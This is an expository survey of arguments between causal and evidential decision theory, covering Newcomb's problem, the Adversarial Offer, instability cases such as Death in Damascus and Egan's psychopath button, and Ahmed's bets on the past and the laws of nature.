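Two-boxers do better if we only compare people whose opaque boxes have the same contents, but Ahmed thinks nobody can justify grouping people that way without begging the question. Schwarz agrees, and adds that Ahmed can't justify his own grouping either. With a 90% predictor, one-boxers get $799,000 more on average if we group people by the evidence they have when they choose, while two-boxers get $1,000 more if we group people by the facts outside their control. Nobody disputes either figure, so more data about who gets rich won't settle the disagreement.

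Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, instead questions whether two-boxers really lack the opportunity to win the million. He starts from a type of story that Harry Frankfurt introduced into the free will debate. Black puts a chip in Jones's brain before an election. Jones can vote for McCain or Obama by pressing one of two buttons, and a certain pattern in his brain always appears shortly before he chooses McCain. If the chip detects the pattern, Black will make Jones choose Obama. The pattern never appears, and Jones votes for Obama of his own accord. Many philosophers would say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain, even though Black never intervened.

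Ahmed changes the story in two steps:

- Black can no longer control Jones. If the chip detects the pattern, Black reprograms the voting machine so that both buttons record a vote for Obama. Jones now has an opportunity to press the McCain button, but he still has no opportunity to vote for McCain.
- The machine pays out money and no longer records votes. The Obama button pays $1,000 and the McCain button pays nothing. If the chip detects the pattern, Black adds $1,000,000 to whatever Jones's button pays.

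This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing the McCain button corresponds to one-boxing. CDT favours the Obama button, which pays $1,000 more whatever the chip has detected. EDT favours the McCain button, as long as Jones thinks the pattern precedes fewer than 99.9% of presses of the Obama button. Ahmed argues that Jones has an opportunity to press the McCain button, but no opportunity to press it without getting the million. Ahmed concludes that Jones has an opportunity to get the million, and can't claim otherwise if he leaves with $1,000.

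This argument also covers a predictor who sometimes makes mistakes. If the pattern precedes nearly all presses of the McCain button, Jones might press it and get nothing. Ahmed compares him to a prisoner behind a combination lock with 100 million settings. The prisoner might guess the right one, but nobody would seriously say that he has an opportunity to leave.

A causal decision theorist can reply that an opportunity, in her sense, is something that would have happened if the person had chosen it. Jones had no opportunity to win the million, because the pattern didn't appear and he would have got nothing if he had pressed the McCain button. But the original Jones did have an opportunity in this sense to vote for McCain, since the chip had detected nothing and Black wasn't about to intervene. Ahmed accepts all of this and claims only that one can't both deny that the original Jones had an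 opportunity and defend two-boxers by saying that they had none. This limits what a causal decision theorist can say about free will, but it doesn't make her position inconsistent.

Ahmed then asks whether lacking an opportunity in this sense is a good excuse. He uses a case from the philosopher William MacAskill in which, if the predictor expected one-boxing, the opaque box contains a wish that would save a million terminally ill children. The transparent box contains a stick of gum. Ahmed thinks it is reasonable to blame someone who takes both boxes. The case is forceful, but the stakes are so lopsided that even a slight doubt about CDT might be reason enough to leave the gum. We might therefore blame the two-boxer as reckless without accepting EDT.

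### Wealth created and wealth held

If average wealth is not a sign of rationality in Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist may want to explain what is. In Gallow's dialogue, Chloe looks for such an explanation because she finds it too drastic to say that choosing rationally has nothing to do with how much one expects to end up with.

She begins by comparing options in the same circumstances. Let U(A | B) be the average utility of option A, weighted by the probabilities of the circumstances given that one chooses B, and let V(A) be U(A | A). Erica calls an option irrational if the alternative has a higher V. Chloe suggests calling an option irrational if the alternative would do better in the circumstances that go with choosing that option. Two-boxing would do $1,000 better than one-boxing in either player's circumstances, so only one-boxing is irrational by Chloe's test.

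Erica replies with a game with two doors, one black and one white. The predictor has put $100 behind whichever door she expects the player *not* to choose, and she is right 80% of the time. On average, someone who chooses black gets $20 but would have got $80 by choosing white, and the reverse is true for someone who chooses white. Both choices are therefore irrational by Chloe's test, but Erica thinks there must be some rational way to play.

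She next lets the players randomise, and asks how different strategies would do over the same long run. But this comparison is unfair in another way. Fixing how often the money is behind each door, and how often the predictor is right about each choice, also fixes how often the player chooses each door. A player with a different strategy therefore couldn't face the same run of doors and be just as predictable. This is also a problem for Wells's condition, because equalising the players' circumstances in this game means comparing a predictable player with an unpredictable one.

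Chloe ends up comparing the options by their losses. The loss from option A is how much better the alternative would have done in A's circumstances, or U(alternative | A) − U(A | A). An option is irrational if the alternative has a smaller loss. She and Erica test this on another game, in which the player chooses envelope X or envelope Y. Y always contains $20. X contains $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and is otherwise empty. The predictor is right 90% of the time.

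| Choice | Average received | Average from the alternative in the same circumstances | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $900,000 | $901,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | −$1,000 |
| Either door | $20 | $80 | $60 |
| Envelope X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Envelope Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

Chloe concludes that, in the long run, people show their rationality by the wealth their choices create, not the wealth they end up with. She compares one-boxers to people who inherit a fortune, since we don't assume that an heir is a wise investor. By this measure, two-boxing is rational and one-boxing isn't. Choosing either door is fine too, because the player can't avoid wasting $60 on average.

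Erica suggests measuring how much each player's fortune grows as a result of her choice, which would put the one-boxer far ahead. Chloe asks her to imagine that the predictor pays the million into the player's bank account the day before, and that the player only has to decide whether to take the $1,000. Erica agrees that this is the same game in every way that matters. In this version, though, a one-boxer's fortune doesn't grow when she chooses, while a two-boxer's grows by $1,000. Chloe thinks the better measure is the difference between what a player has and what she would have had if she had chosen differently, which is the same in both versions.

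This explains how a rational person could be predictably poor, but it won't persuade a one-boxer. Erica accepts that leaving the $1,000 behind didn't cause the million to be there, but she still thinks her choice deserves credit for it, because the choice was strong evidence that the million was there. The envelope game is also uncomfortable for Chloe, who has to recommend X even though it pays half as much as Y on average. A two-boxer can at least say that she did better than she would have done with one box, but someone who takes X usually finds it empty and would have been $20 richer with Y.

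### An argument from actual value

Spencer and Wells try to show that two-boxing is rational without using U or V as a premise. They also avoid the principle that one should never choose a causally dominated option, because they think it is false. Their counterexample is a game called the Semi-Frustrater. A player presses a white or a black button, with either hand, and gets whatever is in the box of the same colour. The predictor has put $100 in the box she expects the player not to choose and left the other empty. She scanned only half of the player's brain, so she predicts 90% of right-handed presses correctly but only 50% of left-handed ones. The player earns an extra $5 for using the right hand.

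Pressing either button with the right hand causally dominates pressing the same button with the left, because it pays $5 more wherever the money is. But players who use their right hand find the $100 only one time in ten and average $15, while those who use their left find it half the time and average $50. Spencer and Wells think the player should use the left hand. They also think that the greater wealth of left-hand players is evidence of their rationality here, since everyone chooses in a room that contains exactly $105. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, one-boxers usually choose in rooms with over a million dollars, and two-boxers in rooms with $1,000.

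A strict follower of CDT could question whether opportunities are equal in this game. A right-hander who presses white and gets $5 would have got nothing by pressing white with her left hand. Left-handers are therefore luckier, in that the money is more often in the box they choose. But the right-hander could have had $105 by pressing the black button with her right hand, whereas an unlucky two-boxer could not have got more than $1,000 whatever she did.

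Spencer and Wells then distinguish what a person *objectively* ought to do, which is to maximise actual value, from what she *rationally* ought to do. Suppose that a middle box contains $9, the right box contains $10 and the left box is empty, but the chooser doesn't know which of the outer boxes holds the $10. Objectively, she should take the right box, but the rational choice is the middle one. The two can come apart because she doesn't know which box is best. Spencer and Wells argue that they can't come apart when she does know, provided that her knowledge is stable, which means that it would survive the supposition that she takes the best option. Their argument for two-boxing is:

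1. If an agent is stably in a position to know that an option has the highest actual value, she is rationally required to take it.
2. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser is stably in a position to know this about two-boxing.
3. So she is rationally required to take both boxes.

The player in Newcomb's problem doesn't know whether two-boxing would bring her $1,000 or $1,001,000, but she knows that it would bring her $1,000 more than one-boxing. She would still know this if she were certain that she would take both boxes. The player in the Semi-Frustrater has no such stable knowledge, because if she became confident that she was about to press white with her right hand, she would think the money was probably in the black box.

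Ahmed suggested a reply to Spencer and Wells in conversation. A one-boxer could say that what matters objectively is the V each option would have if the agent knew all the facts that her choice is no evidence about. The contents of the opaque box are not among those facts, so one-boxing has the higher V. Spencer and Wells find this very hard to believe. Suppose that the person choosing between the three boxes thinks she has slightly good intuition, so that choosing an outer box is weak evidence that it holds the $10. The location of the $10 is then no longer one of those facts. On Ahmed's suggestion, the objectively best choice is the middle box with $9, even though the right box contains $10.

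This seems a good objection to that suggestion. A one-boxer could still reject the link between objective and rational choice, and say that rationality sometimes requires a person to take an option she knows will leave her worse off than the alternative would have. Ahmed comes close to saying this in his book, where he agrees that two-boxing is best given the chooser's situation but calls this beside the point. So Spencer and Wells have made clear what one-boxers have to accept, but they haven't shown that one-boxers contradict themselves.

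### Whether the argument can settle the dispute

Lewis, who favoured taking both boxes, thought that the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument ended in a standoff. Other philosophers have since defended this view. They suggest that to compare choices fairly by their average results, we should compare people whose circumstances are the same except for their choices and whatever their choices make a difference to. Both sides can accept this condition. It rules out inferring anything from the wealth of blue-eyed people in Bluecomb, because people's choices make no difference to their eye colour.

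But the two sides disagree about whether one-boxing makes a difference to the contents of the opaque box. If making a difference means causing something, one-boxing makes none, and comparing Eva with Casey is unfair. If it can also mean being evidence for something, the comparison is fair and Eva's wealth counts in her favour. The argument therefore works against CDT only if one rejects the causal meaning, which already involves rejecting CDT. Schwarz similarly concludes that such arguments always beg the question when used to choose between decision rules.

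A draw favours CDT, since its critics offered the argument as a refutation. It doesn't show that two-boxing is rational, because the causal reply relies on the same disputed idea of what can be credited to a choice. To do better, critics need a premise that doesn't compare people who found different amounts of money in front of them. They have proposed that it is irrational to lose money one could have kept, or to accept a certain loss. Wells, by contrast, uses a fair coin to build a case in which he thinks opportunities are equal and followers of EDT end up poorer.

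## Cases in which a predictor takes money from the causal decision theorist

A two-boxer who wins only $1,000 can blame the predictor for leaving her nothing more to win. She would have no such excuse if she had paid away her own money when she could have kept it. Some critics therefore look for cases in which a follower of CDT pays for something that loses money on average. They assume that it is irrational to buy something one expects to lose money on when one can decline for free.

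This premise may be harder to reject than one about missed gains. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, point out that every theory misses gains somewhere, because someone could pay people for following a rival theory. But such a scheme doesn't make anyone lose money they could have kept by walking away. They also give a practical reason. Hardly anyone will ever face Newcomb's problem, so a follower of CDT may not care what it would cost him there. But if CDT leads him to hand his money to other people, those people have a reason to seek him out.

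A predictor won't make money from causal decision theorists by charging them to play Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is nearly perfect, a convinced two-boxer expects to find the opaque box empty, so he won't pay much more than $1,000 to play.

### The Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer's main case is called the Adversarial Offer. A seller has two boxes for sale at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday she predicted what he would do, and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both of them think she has a 75% chance of being right, whatever he does. He has no coin or other random device that could surprise her. His gains and losses are:

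| | She predicted box 1 | She predicted box 2 | She predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If he buys box 1, there is a 75% chance that she predicted this and left it empty. The box is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, so his expected loss is $0.25. The same is true of box 2. Declining has a V of zero, so EDT recommends it.

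CDT recommends buying. Let p1, p2 and p0 be the buyer's probabilities that she predicted box 1, box 2 and no purchase. Box 1 holds money unless she predicted box 1, so it holds money with probability p2 + p0. Similarly, box 2 holds money with probability p1 + p0. These two probabilities add up to 1 + p0, because p1, p2 and p0 add up to 1. At least one of them is therefore one half or more, and that box has a causal expected content of at least $1.50. Buying it has a U of at least $0.50, whatever the buyer believes about the prediction.

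The seller doesn't have to be this accurate, let alone as accurate as the predictor in Nozick's story. If she is right 55% of the time, she can use prizes of $2.10 instead of $3. At least one box then has a causal expected content of $1.05 or more, but a buyer gets only 0.45 × $2.10, or about $0.95, on average. Any accuracy above 50% is enough if the prize is slightly above $2. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to rock-paper-scissors, in which most people make predictable moves. By October 2020, one online program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost.

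Lewis's defence of the poor two-boxer doesn't apply well here, because a buyer who finds his box empty could have bought the other box, which held $3, or kept his dollar.

A causal decision theorist can answer that declining means forgoing a profit. When someone declines, the seller has usually predicted it and put $3 in both boxes, so he would have made $2 by buying either one. Even if she expected him to buy, one of the boxes holds $3. Declining is therefore never the best choice available, whereas a buyer makes the best choice a quarter of the time.

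The premise is also ambiguous in the same way as "expected return". The buyer expects to lose $0.25 by V, but to gain at least $0.50 by U. The critic has to mean V, and a causal decision theorist can ask why V should matter here if it doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem. This reply is uncomfortable because the buyer adopts the seller's view as soon as he pays. He then thinks that his box is probably empty and worth less than a dollar, and he could have worked out before paying that he would think so.

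But a critic can't rely on foreseeable regret alone. Someone who is sure that he will decline thinks that both boxes are probably full, so he will regret declining too. A rule against choosing what one can foresee regretting would therefore exclude all three options. The critic has to add that losing a dollar is worse than missing a profit, or that V is the right measure of what one stands to lose.

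### A certain loss

Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a longer version, in which the buyer is certain to lose. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. She doesn't try to predict whether the buyer will accept, and he cannot commit on Monday to a choice on Tuesday.

The buyer follows CDT, so he knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday unless he pays to cancel. He thinks that box, whichever it is, has only a 25% chance of holding money. On Monday, he evaluates his future purchase as he would someone else's. He therefore expects to lose $0.25 if the sale goes ahead and $0.20 if he cancels, so he pays to cancel. He is then certain to lose $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

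Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*. They often require that the bookmaker know no more than the customer, and the seller seems to break this rule because she has predicted what the buyer will do. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this problem by having a third party make the prediction and fill the boxes. The seller never looks inside, so she knows no more about their contents than the buyer does.

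The loss is now certain, so the critic no longer has to say which kind of expectation matters. But it is less clear which choice was the mistake. Paying on Monday makes sense for anyone who foresees the purchase on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that someone who followed EDT on Monday would also pay if he knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday. So a causal decision theorist can defend the payment, but he still has to defend the purchase, which still maximises U but not V.

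He also has to explain why his view of the purchase changes overnight. In Newcomb's problem, CDT can reasonably favour committing to one box before the prediction and taking two boxes after it, because only the early commitment can influence the prediction. Here the seller made her prediction on Sunday, so nothing the buyer does on Monday or Tuesday can influence it, and he learns nothing new about the boxes between those days. The only difference is that he is now making a choice he was previously predicting. This change of view seems to me more troubling than the loss of $0.20.

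A causal decision theorist could try to avoid changing his view by sticking on Tuesday to whatever plan looked best on Monday. He would then never pay the $0.20, because refusing both offers is a better plan than paying. But the seller has already made her prediction by Monday, so the plan with the highest U is to buy one of the boxes. As Oesterheld and Conitzer observe, he avoids the certain loss but still loses money, now $0.25 on average.

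### Advice that changes as one follows it

The buyer's problem is an example of *instability*. CDT's advice is unstable when an act looks worse the more likely the agent is to do it, because leaning towards the act is evidence about what it would bring about.

The standard example is Death in Damascus, in which Death waits in the city where he expects to find the traveller. Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* uses a version in which both journeys cost the same but Death tends to guess Damascus. The traveller has a 90% chance of meeting Death if she goes to Damascus and a 60% chance if she goes to Aleppo. Living is worth 10 and dying is worth 0.

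Let a be her probability that she will go to Aleppo. The chance that Death is in Damascus is then 0.9(1 − a) + 0.4a, and going to Aleppo saves her life if he is. This gives:

U(Aleppo) = 9 − 5a

U(Damascus) = 1 + 5a

If she is sure that she will go to Damascus, Aleppo looks better by 9 to 1, and if she is sure of Aleppo, Damascus looks better by 6 to 4. The two are equal only when a, her probability of going to Aleppo, is 0.8. EDT consistently recommends Aleppo, because V is 4 for Aleppo and 1 for Damascus. Functional decision theory, a newer rival to both theories, also gives stable advice.

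Gallow is most disturbed by how predictable the changes are. The traveller knew before she chose that choosing Aleppo would be evidence that Death was there. Yet according to CDT, this evidence gives her a reason to reconsider once she has chosen. Gallow thinks a theory of rational choice should take account of such information before any advice is drawn from it. Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden also argued against this feature of CDT in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (2016), though Gallow doesn't endorse their arguments.

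In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan used instability to build cases in which CDT seems to give plainly bad advice. In the best known, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is fairly sure that he isn't one, and also fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. Suppose that his utilities are:

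| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | 10 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 |

Suppose also that he is 90% likely to be a psychopath if he presses and 1% likely if he doesn't. V is −80 for pressing and 0 for not pressing, so EDT recommends not pressing. Pressing wouldn't turn Paul into a psychopath, so CDT uses his current credence that he is one. If he starts out sure that he won't press, that credence is 1%, U(press) is 9, and CDT recommends pressing. If he then comes to think that he has an even chance of pressing, U(press) falls to −35.5.

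Most people think Paul shouldn't press the button. *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory* (Mohajeri, 2023) describes Egan's method as a recipe for turning Newcomb problems into counterexamples to CDT. The recipe led several philosophers to design theories that would recommend both not pressing and taking two boxes.

Egan's case is less of a problem for CDT than the Adversarial Offer in one respect. As Paul comes to expect that he will press the button, CDT starts to recommend the safe option. In the Adversarial Offer, CDT never recommends keeping the dollar, whatever the buyer comes to believe.

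### Deliberating until one's beliefs settle

James Joyce answers Egan by denying that Paul should act on his first calculation. In Joyce's view, a person should act on U only once it reflects all the relevant evidence that is freely available to her, including what she learns by deliberating. Paul learns that pressing looks attractive, so he becomes more confident that he will press, and therefore that he is a psychopath. This makes pressing look worse. He should keep revising his beliefs until they stop changing.

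With the numbers above, Paul's beliefs stop changing when he is about 10% confident that he will press, because both options then have a U of zero. The traveller's beliefs stop changing when she is 80% confident that she will go to Aleppo. According to Gallow, a theory of this kind might then require the traveller to use a random process that gives her an 80% probability of going to Aleppo, or it might allow her to pick either city. On the second version, Paul no longer has to press the button, but he still may.

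This doesn't help the buyer. If he leans towards declining, he becomes more confident that the seller filled both boxes, and buying looks better. If he leans towards box 1, box 2 looks better. His beliefs settle when he is sure that he will buy and thinks he is equally likely to choose either box. Each box then has a causal expected content of at least $1.50, so he picks one. If the seller predicts his choice correctly 75% of the time, the buyer loses $0.25 on average.

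He would do well if he could pick in a way that she couldn't foresee. She would then be right only half the time, and he would gain $0.50 on average. A defender of CDT might therefore say that a rational buyer would make himself unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer give several replies:

- CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to picking a box. A buyer who breaks ties in alphabetical order follows CDT just as well, and the seller can easily predict him.
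- The seller might be able to see whether he tosses a coin, and empty both boxes if he does. Buying at random then has a U of about −$1, so CDT recommends picking a box without the coin.
- Some choosers can't be unpredictable. A seller who has the source code of a deterministic computer program can work out exactly what it will do, and it would be odd to conclude that no such program could follow CDT.

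The last reply is the most important because it doesn't depend on the seller's tricks. Some people are predictable, and CDT is supposed to apply to their choices too.

Another proposal is to choose only a *ratifiable* option, meaning an option that still has the highest U once the agent is sure of choosing it. Two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem. But none of the buyer's three options is ratifiable, so the requirement doesn't help him decide unless he can also pick between the two boxes at random, in a way the predictor can't predict.

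### Other versions of causal decision theory

Joyce's theory belongs to one of four families that Weatherson distinguishes by what they recommend in the opposite kind of case, in which each option looks best once one expects to choose it. Suppose a nearly perfect predictor has set the prizes behind two doors. The left door pays $60 if she predicted left and $50 if she predicted right. The right door pays nothing if she predicted left and $70 if she predicted right. The four families differ on which door to choose.

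| Defenders | The two doors | The Adversarial Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Frank Arntzenius, Johan Gustafsson | Right, because $70 is more than $60 | No option is ratifiable without an unpredictable mixture |
| Ralph Wedgwood, Gallow, Abelard Podgorski, David Barnett | Left, because $60 + $50 is more than $0 + $70 | Buy, on Gallow's and Barnett's theories |
| Jack Spencer, Melissa Fusco | Either | The rule for the doors doesn't apply |
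| Joyce | Right if one starts out more than 75% confident of choosing right, otherwise left | Buy either box |

Gallow designed his theory to deal with instability, so it looks the most promising for the buyer. He thinks one should ignore news about how good one's circumstances are, but not news about how much one's choice improves them. With two options, this means choosing the one with the smaller loss, in the sense Chloe used in his dialogue. If the traveller goes to Aleppo, she expects Damascus would have been better by 2. If she goes to Damascus, she expects Aleppo would have been better by 8. So she should go to Aleppo, however confident she is at the start that she will go there.

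When there are more than two options, Gallow compares them in pairs. He ranks the comparisons from largest difference to smallest and works down the list, dropping any preference that would form a cycle with those above it. He applies this to the Frustrater, which Oesterheld and Conitzer describe as closely related to their own game. The player chooses box A, B or C, and C always contains $40. If the predictor expected A, she put $100 in B; if she expected B, she put $100 in A; and if she expected C, she put $40 in both A and B. She is right 80% of the time, and her mistakes are evenly divided.

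Someone who takes A gets $14 on average and would have got $40 from C, so her loss is $26. Someone who takes C gets $40 and would have got $42 on average from A, so her loss is $2. Gallow's theory therefore recommends C, whereas ordinary CDT always prefers A or B.

But his theory doesn't protect the buyer in the Adversarial Offer. If he buys a box, his loss compared with declining is $0.25. If he declines, there is at least a 75% chance that any given box holds $3, so his loss compared with buying it is at least $1.25. Buying has the smaller loss, and the two boxes are equally good, so the comparisons don't form a cycle. Barnett makes the same pairwise comparisons and gets the same answer.

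The two games differ in what the predictor does when she expects the safe choice. In the Frustrater, she leaves other boxes worth about as much as the safe one, whereas in the Adversarial Offer she leaves two bargains. Suppose the seller put only $1.10 in each box when she expected no purchase, and her mistakes were evenly divided. Ordinary CDT would still recommend buying, but Gallow's theory would recommend declining, because the loss from buying would be about $0.49 and the loss from declining $0.20.

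Wedgwood's theory scores each outcome against a benchmark for the circumstances in which it occurs, and its advice can depend on the choice of benchmark. If the benchmark is the average payoff of the three options, and the seller's mistakes are evenly divided, buying scores about −$0.71 and declining about −$1.08, so the buyer should buy. If the benchmark were the best payoff available, he should decline, because a decliner always falls $2 short of it, while a buyer falls $3 short three-quarters of the time, or $2.25 on average. This benchmark would still favour two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, since two-boxing always gets the best payoff available. So a theory can recommend declining the Adversarial Offer without recommending one-boxing, though its benchmark would need a better justification than that it gives the right answer here. Mohajeri assumes that earlier critics have refuted Wedgwood's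 theory.

Dorothy Edgington proposed another theory in response to Egan. She weights each consequence by the probability, given that one does the act, that the act will help to bring it about. Her theory is meant to forbid Paul from pressing the button but permit smoking when a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Mohajeri argues that it fails to permit smoking in that case. He supposes that 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers get cancer, that a life without cancer is worth 10, and that smoking adds 1.

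The consequences of smoking are then a short life with the pleasure of smoking and a long life with that pleasure. Smoking doesn't shorten the smoker's life, but it produces the pleasure, so it helps to bring about either consequence as a whole. The weights are therefore the chances of cancer given each act. Smoking is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5 and quitting is worth 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8, as they are for EDT. Edgington got the opposite result by asking only whether smoking affects the length of one's life. Mohajeri replies that this arbitrarily picks out one part of each consequence, and reports that Edgington agreed in an email that it wasn't a proper way to average the values. If he is right, her theory is equivalent to EDT and would therefore turn down the Adversarial Offer.

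### When the evidence doesn't support exact probabilities

Another reply is that the buyer's evidence may not justify the probabilities he needs to calculate U. Some philosophers think that evidence can be too unspecific to justify any exact probability. The buyer knows how often the seller is right, so he knows how likely box 1 is to be empty if he buys it. It is less clear that he knows the unconditional probability that box 1 is empty. If he doesn't, neither box has a definite U, and the rule to maximise U doesn't require him to buy.

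The exact probabilities matter because they determine which box has a positive U, even though some box has one whatever the probabilities are. If the seller probably predicted box 1, only box 2 may be worth buying, and the reverse holds if she probably predicted box 2. Neither purchase beats declining on every assignment of probabilities, whereas two-boxing in Newcomb's problem beats one-boxing by $1,000 on every assignment. A causal decision theorist without exact probabilities can therefore have a firm reason to two-box and no such reason to buy a box from the seller.

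He still needs a rule for choosing. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider one on which he judges each option by the probabilities that are worst for it. The worst case for either box is that the seller predicted he would choose it, which makes it worth −$1. Declining is worth $0, so he declines. He can foresee this on Monday, so he also keeps his $0.20. The rule violates the principle that a rational person should always accept one of two bets when one of them wins whenever the other loses. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an argument by the philosopher Seamus Bradley that people without exact probabilities shouldn't accept that principle.

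Other rules don't help. One rule permits any option that has the highest U on at least one of the probability assignments one takes seriously. It never permits declining, because declining never has the highest U. Judging options by their worst case has its own drawbacks, since it can lead people to turn down free information.

A critic could also supply the missing evidence by supposing that the seller publishes her records for thousands of past customers, all of whom bought a box. She filled exactly one box each time, box 1 as often as box 2, and 75% of the customers picked the empty one. A new buyer who isn't yet leaning towards either box has good reason to give each a 50% chance of holding the money. CDT then recommends buying, even though the past customers lost $0.25 on average.

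A defender could answer that the 50% figure is no longer justified once the buyer leans towards a box, since his leaning is further evidence about what the seller predicted. That is true, but it only changes which box CDT recommends. So the appeal to unspecific evidence helps a buyer who has no exact probabilities and is cautious about the worst case, but not one who has well-founded probabilities and simply maximises U.

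Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case a "devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT". It is a strong objection to the rule to maximise U, because the buyer loses money that he could have kept and can't give the usual excuse that his opportunities were poor. It is a weaker objection to two-boxing. Neither box is worth buying in every circumstance, so declining isn't causally dominated, and someone can keep his dollar here and still take both boxes from Newcomb's predictor. To show that two-boxing itself is irrational, a critic needs a different case, and some have tried to find one in bets that are certain to lose even without a predictor.

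## Bets on the past and on the laws of nature

Arif Ahmed devised a bet that a follower of CDT is certain to lose, although it involves no predictor and only one choice. He relies on a modest-looking version of the normative premise, which is that nobody should take a bet they are certain to lose when they could take one they are certain to win. CDT recommends the losing bet because it causally dominates the winning one, so the premise, if true, counts against the reasoning behind two-boxing itself.

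### Suzie's bet

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed imagines that Billy has a slip of paper with a proposition, P, written on it. Suzie must take one of two bets:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

P is the proposition that the past determines that Suzie will now take Bet 2. Suzie believes in determinism, the view that the state of the world at any past time, together with the laws of nature, determines everything that happens later. So she knows that if she takes Bet 2, the past determined that she would, which makes P true and wins her $1. If she takes Bet 1, the past determined that she would take Bet 1, so P is false and she loses $1. V is therefore −$1 for Bet 1 and $1 for Bet 2, so EDT recommends Bet 2.

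CDT recommends Bet 1. The truth of P depends on what the world was like long ago, which Suzie can't affect. If p is her probability for P, then:

U(Bet 1) = $10p − $1(1 − p) = $11p − $1

U(Bet 2) = $1p − $10(1 − p) = $11p − $10

Bet 1 is better by $9 for every value of p, because it pays $9 more in each column.

Ahmed then states P more carefully. Suzie raises her hand to take Bet 1 and lowers it to take Bet 2. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws of the actual world, determines that she lowers her hand. The word "actual" matters because CDT considers what would happen if Suzie acted differently. Suppose she is going to lower her hand. On Lewis's account of such counterfactuals, if she had raised it, the past would have been the same until just before she acted, when what he called a small miracle, such as a neuron firing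 in violation of the actual laws, would have led her to raise it. The world of 10 million BC would have been the same, so P would still have been true and Suzie would have won $10. CDT therefore gives weight to a $10 win, although Suzie knows that nobody who takes Bet 1 ever gets it.

### What the bet assumes

Ahmed's case needs no predictor because the past and the laws already settle what Suzie will do. He thinks this makes it harder to dismiss than Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor. Richard Jeffrey joked that only a "space cadet" would believe in such a predictor, but many sensible people are *soft determinists*, who think that the past determines our choices and that we still choose freely. Ahmed only needs Suzie to be free in the weak sense that a theory of rational choice should apply to her decision.

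A causal decision theorist could deny that she is free even in this sense. Ahmed replies that any evidence for determinism would then be evidence that CDT doesn't apply to people like us. He also gives a version in which the laws involve chance. Suppose that, whichever bet Suzie takes, it is 80% likely that the distant past was of the kind that tends to lead to that bet. Bet 1 wins $3 if the past was of the kind that tends to lead to Bet 2, and otherwise loses $1. Bet 2 wins $1 if the past was of that same kind, and otherwise loses $3. Bet 1 is $2 better whatever the past was like, but it loses $0.20 on average, while Bet 2 gains $0.20. This version doesn't require determinism, but the loss is no longer certain, so the critic must again rely on a premise about expected losses.

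It also matters how Billy settles the bet. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a blog post on Ahmed's book, Schwarz points out that Billy might just watch Suzie's hand and infer whether P is true. The payoff would then depend on what she does, and CDT would also recommend Bet 2. The case produces a conflict only if the payoff depends on the ancient state of the world itself.

Schwarz also thinks that the phrase "the actual world" can mislead us. Suppose someone is going to bet on the proposition that everything is just as it actually is, which seems impossible to lose. If she had bet against the proposition instead, her bet would have been different from how it actually is, so she would have won. CDT therefore seems to advise betting against a logical truth, but only because we have read the proposition in two ways. We may be making a similar mistake about P if we think Suzie can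 make it true by lowering her hand.

Schwarz prefers a version without a bet. In it, the chooser has strong evidence for a particular deterministic system of laws. She badly wants the world of 10,000 years ago to have been in a state that, together with those laws, entails that she lowers her hand. She also enjoys raising her hand. Ahmed thinks she should lower it. Schwarz is less sure, but leans towards raising it because the case looks to him like a disguised version of Newcomb's problem.

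### The bet on the laws

Another of Ahmed's cases troubles Schwarz much more. In the version from Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, a scientist is finishing a paper on whether a deterministic system of laws, L, governs the universe. She is almost certain that it does. She can endorse L or deny it, and she cares only about being right. Obviously she should endorse L, but CDT combined with Lewis's account of counterfactuals permits her to deny it:

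- Suppose L is true and she is going to endorse it. If she had denied it, a small miracle would have violated L, so L would have been false and her denial would have been correct.
- Suppose L is true and she is going to deny it. If she had endorsed it, L would again have been false, so her endorsement would have been a mistake.

So if L is true, endorsing it would do no better than denying it. The same holds if L is false. Denying L therefore has at least as high a U as endorsing it, however strong her evidence for L is.

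In an earlier post, *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz traced both problems to a common source. In CDT, we hold fixed whatever our choice can't affect. We can't affect the distant past or the laws, but if the laws are deterministic, the two together entail what we will do, so we can't hold both fixed and still consider different choices. Lewis's account holds the past fixed and lets the laws vary, which produces the wrong answer in the bet on the laws.

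### Elga's dilemma

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no theory in a very broad class, which he calls *suppositional*, can handle both kinds of case. On these theories, an option's value is its average utility, calculated with the probabilities one has on the supposition that one takes it. EDT and most versions of CDT are suppositional, and differ only in the kind of supposition they use.

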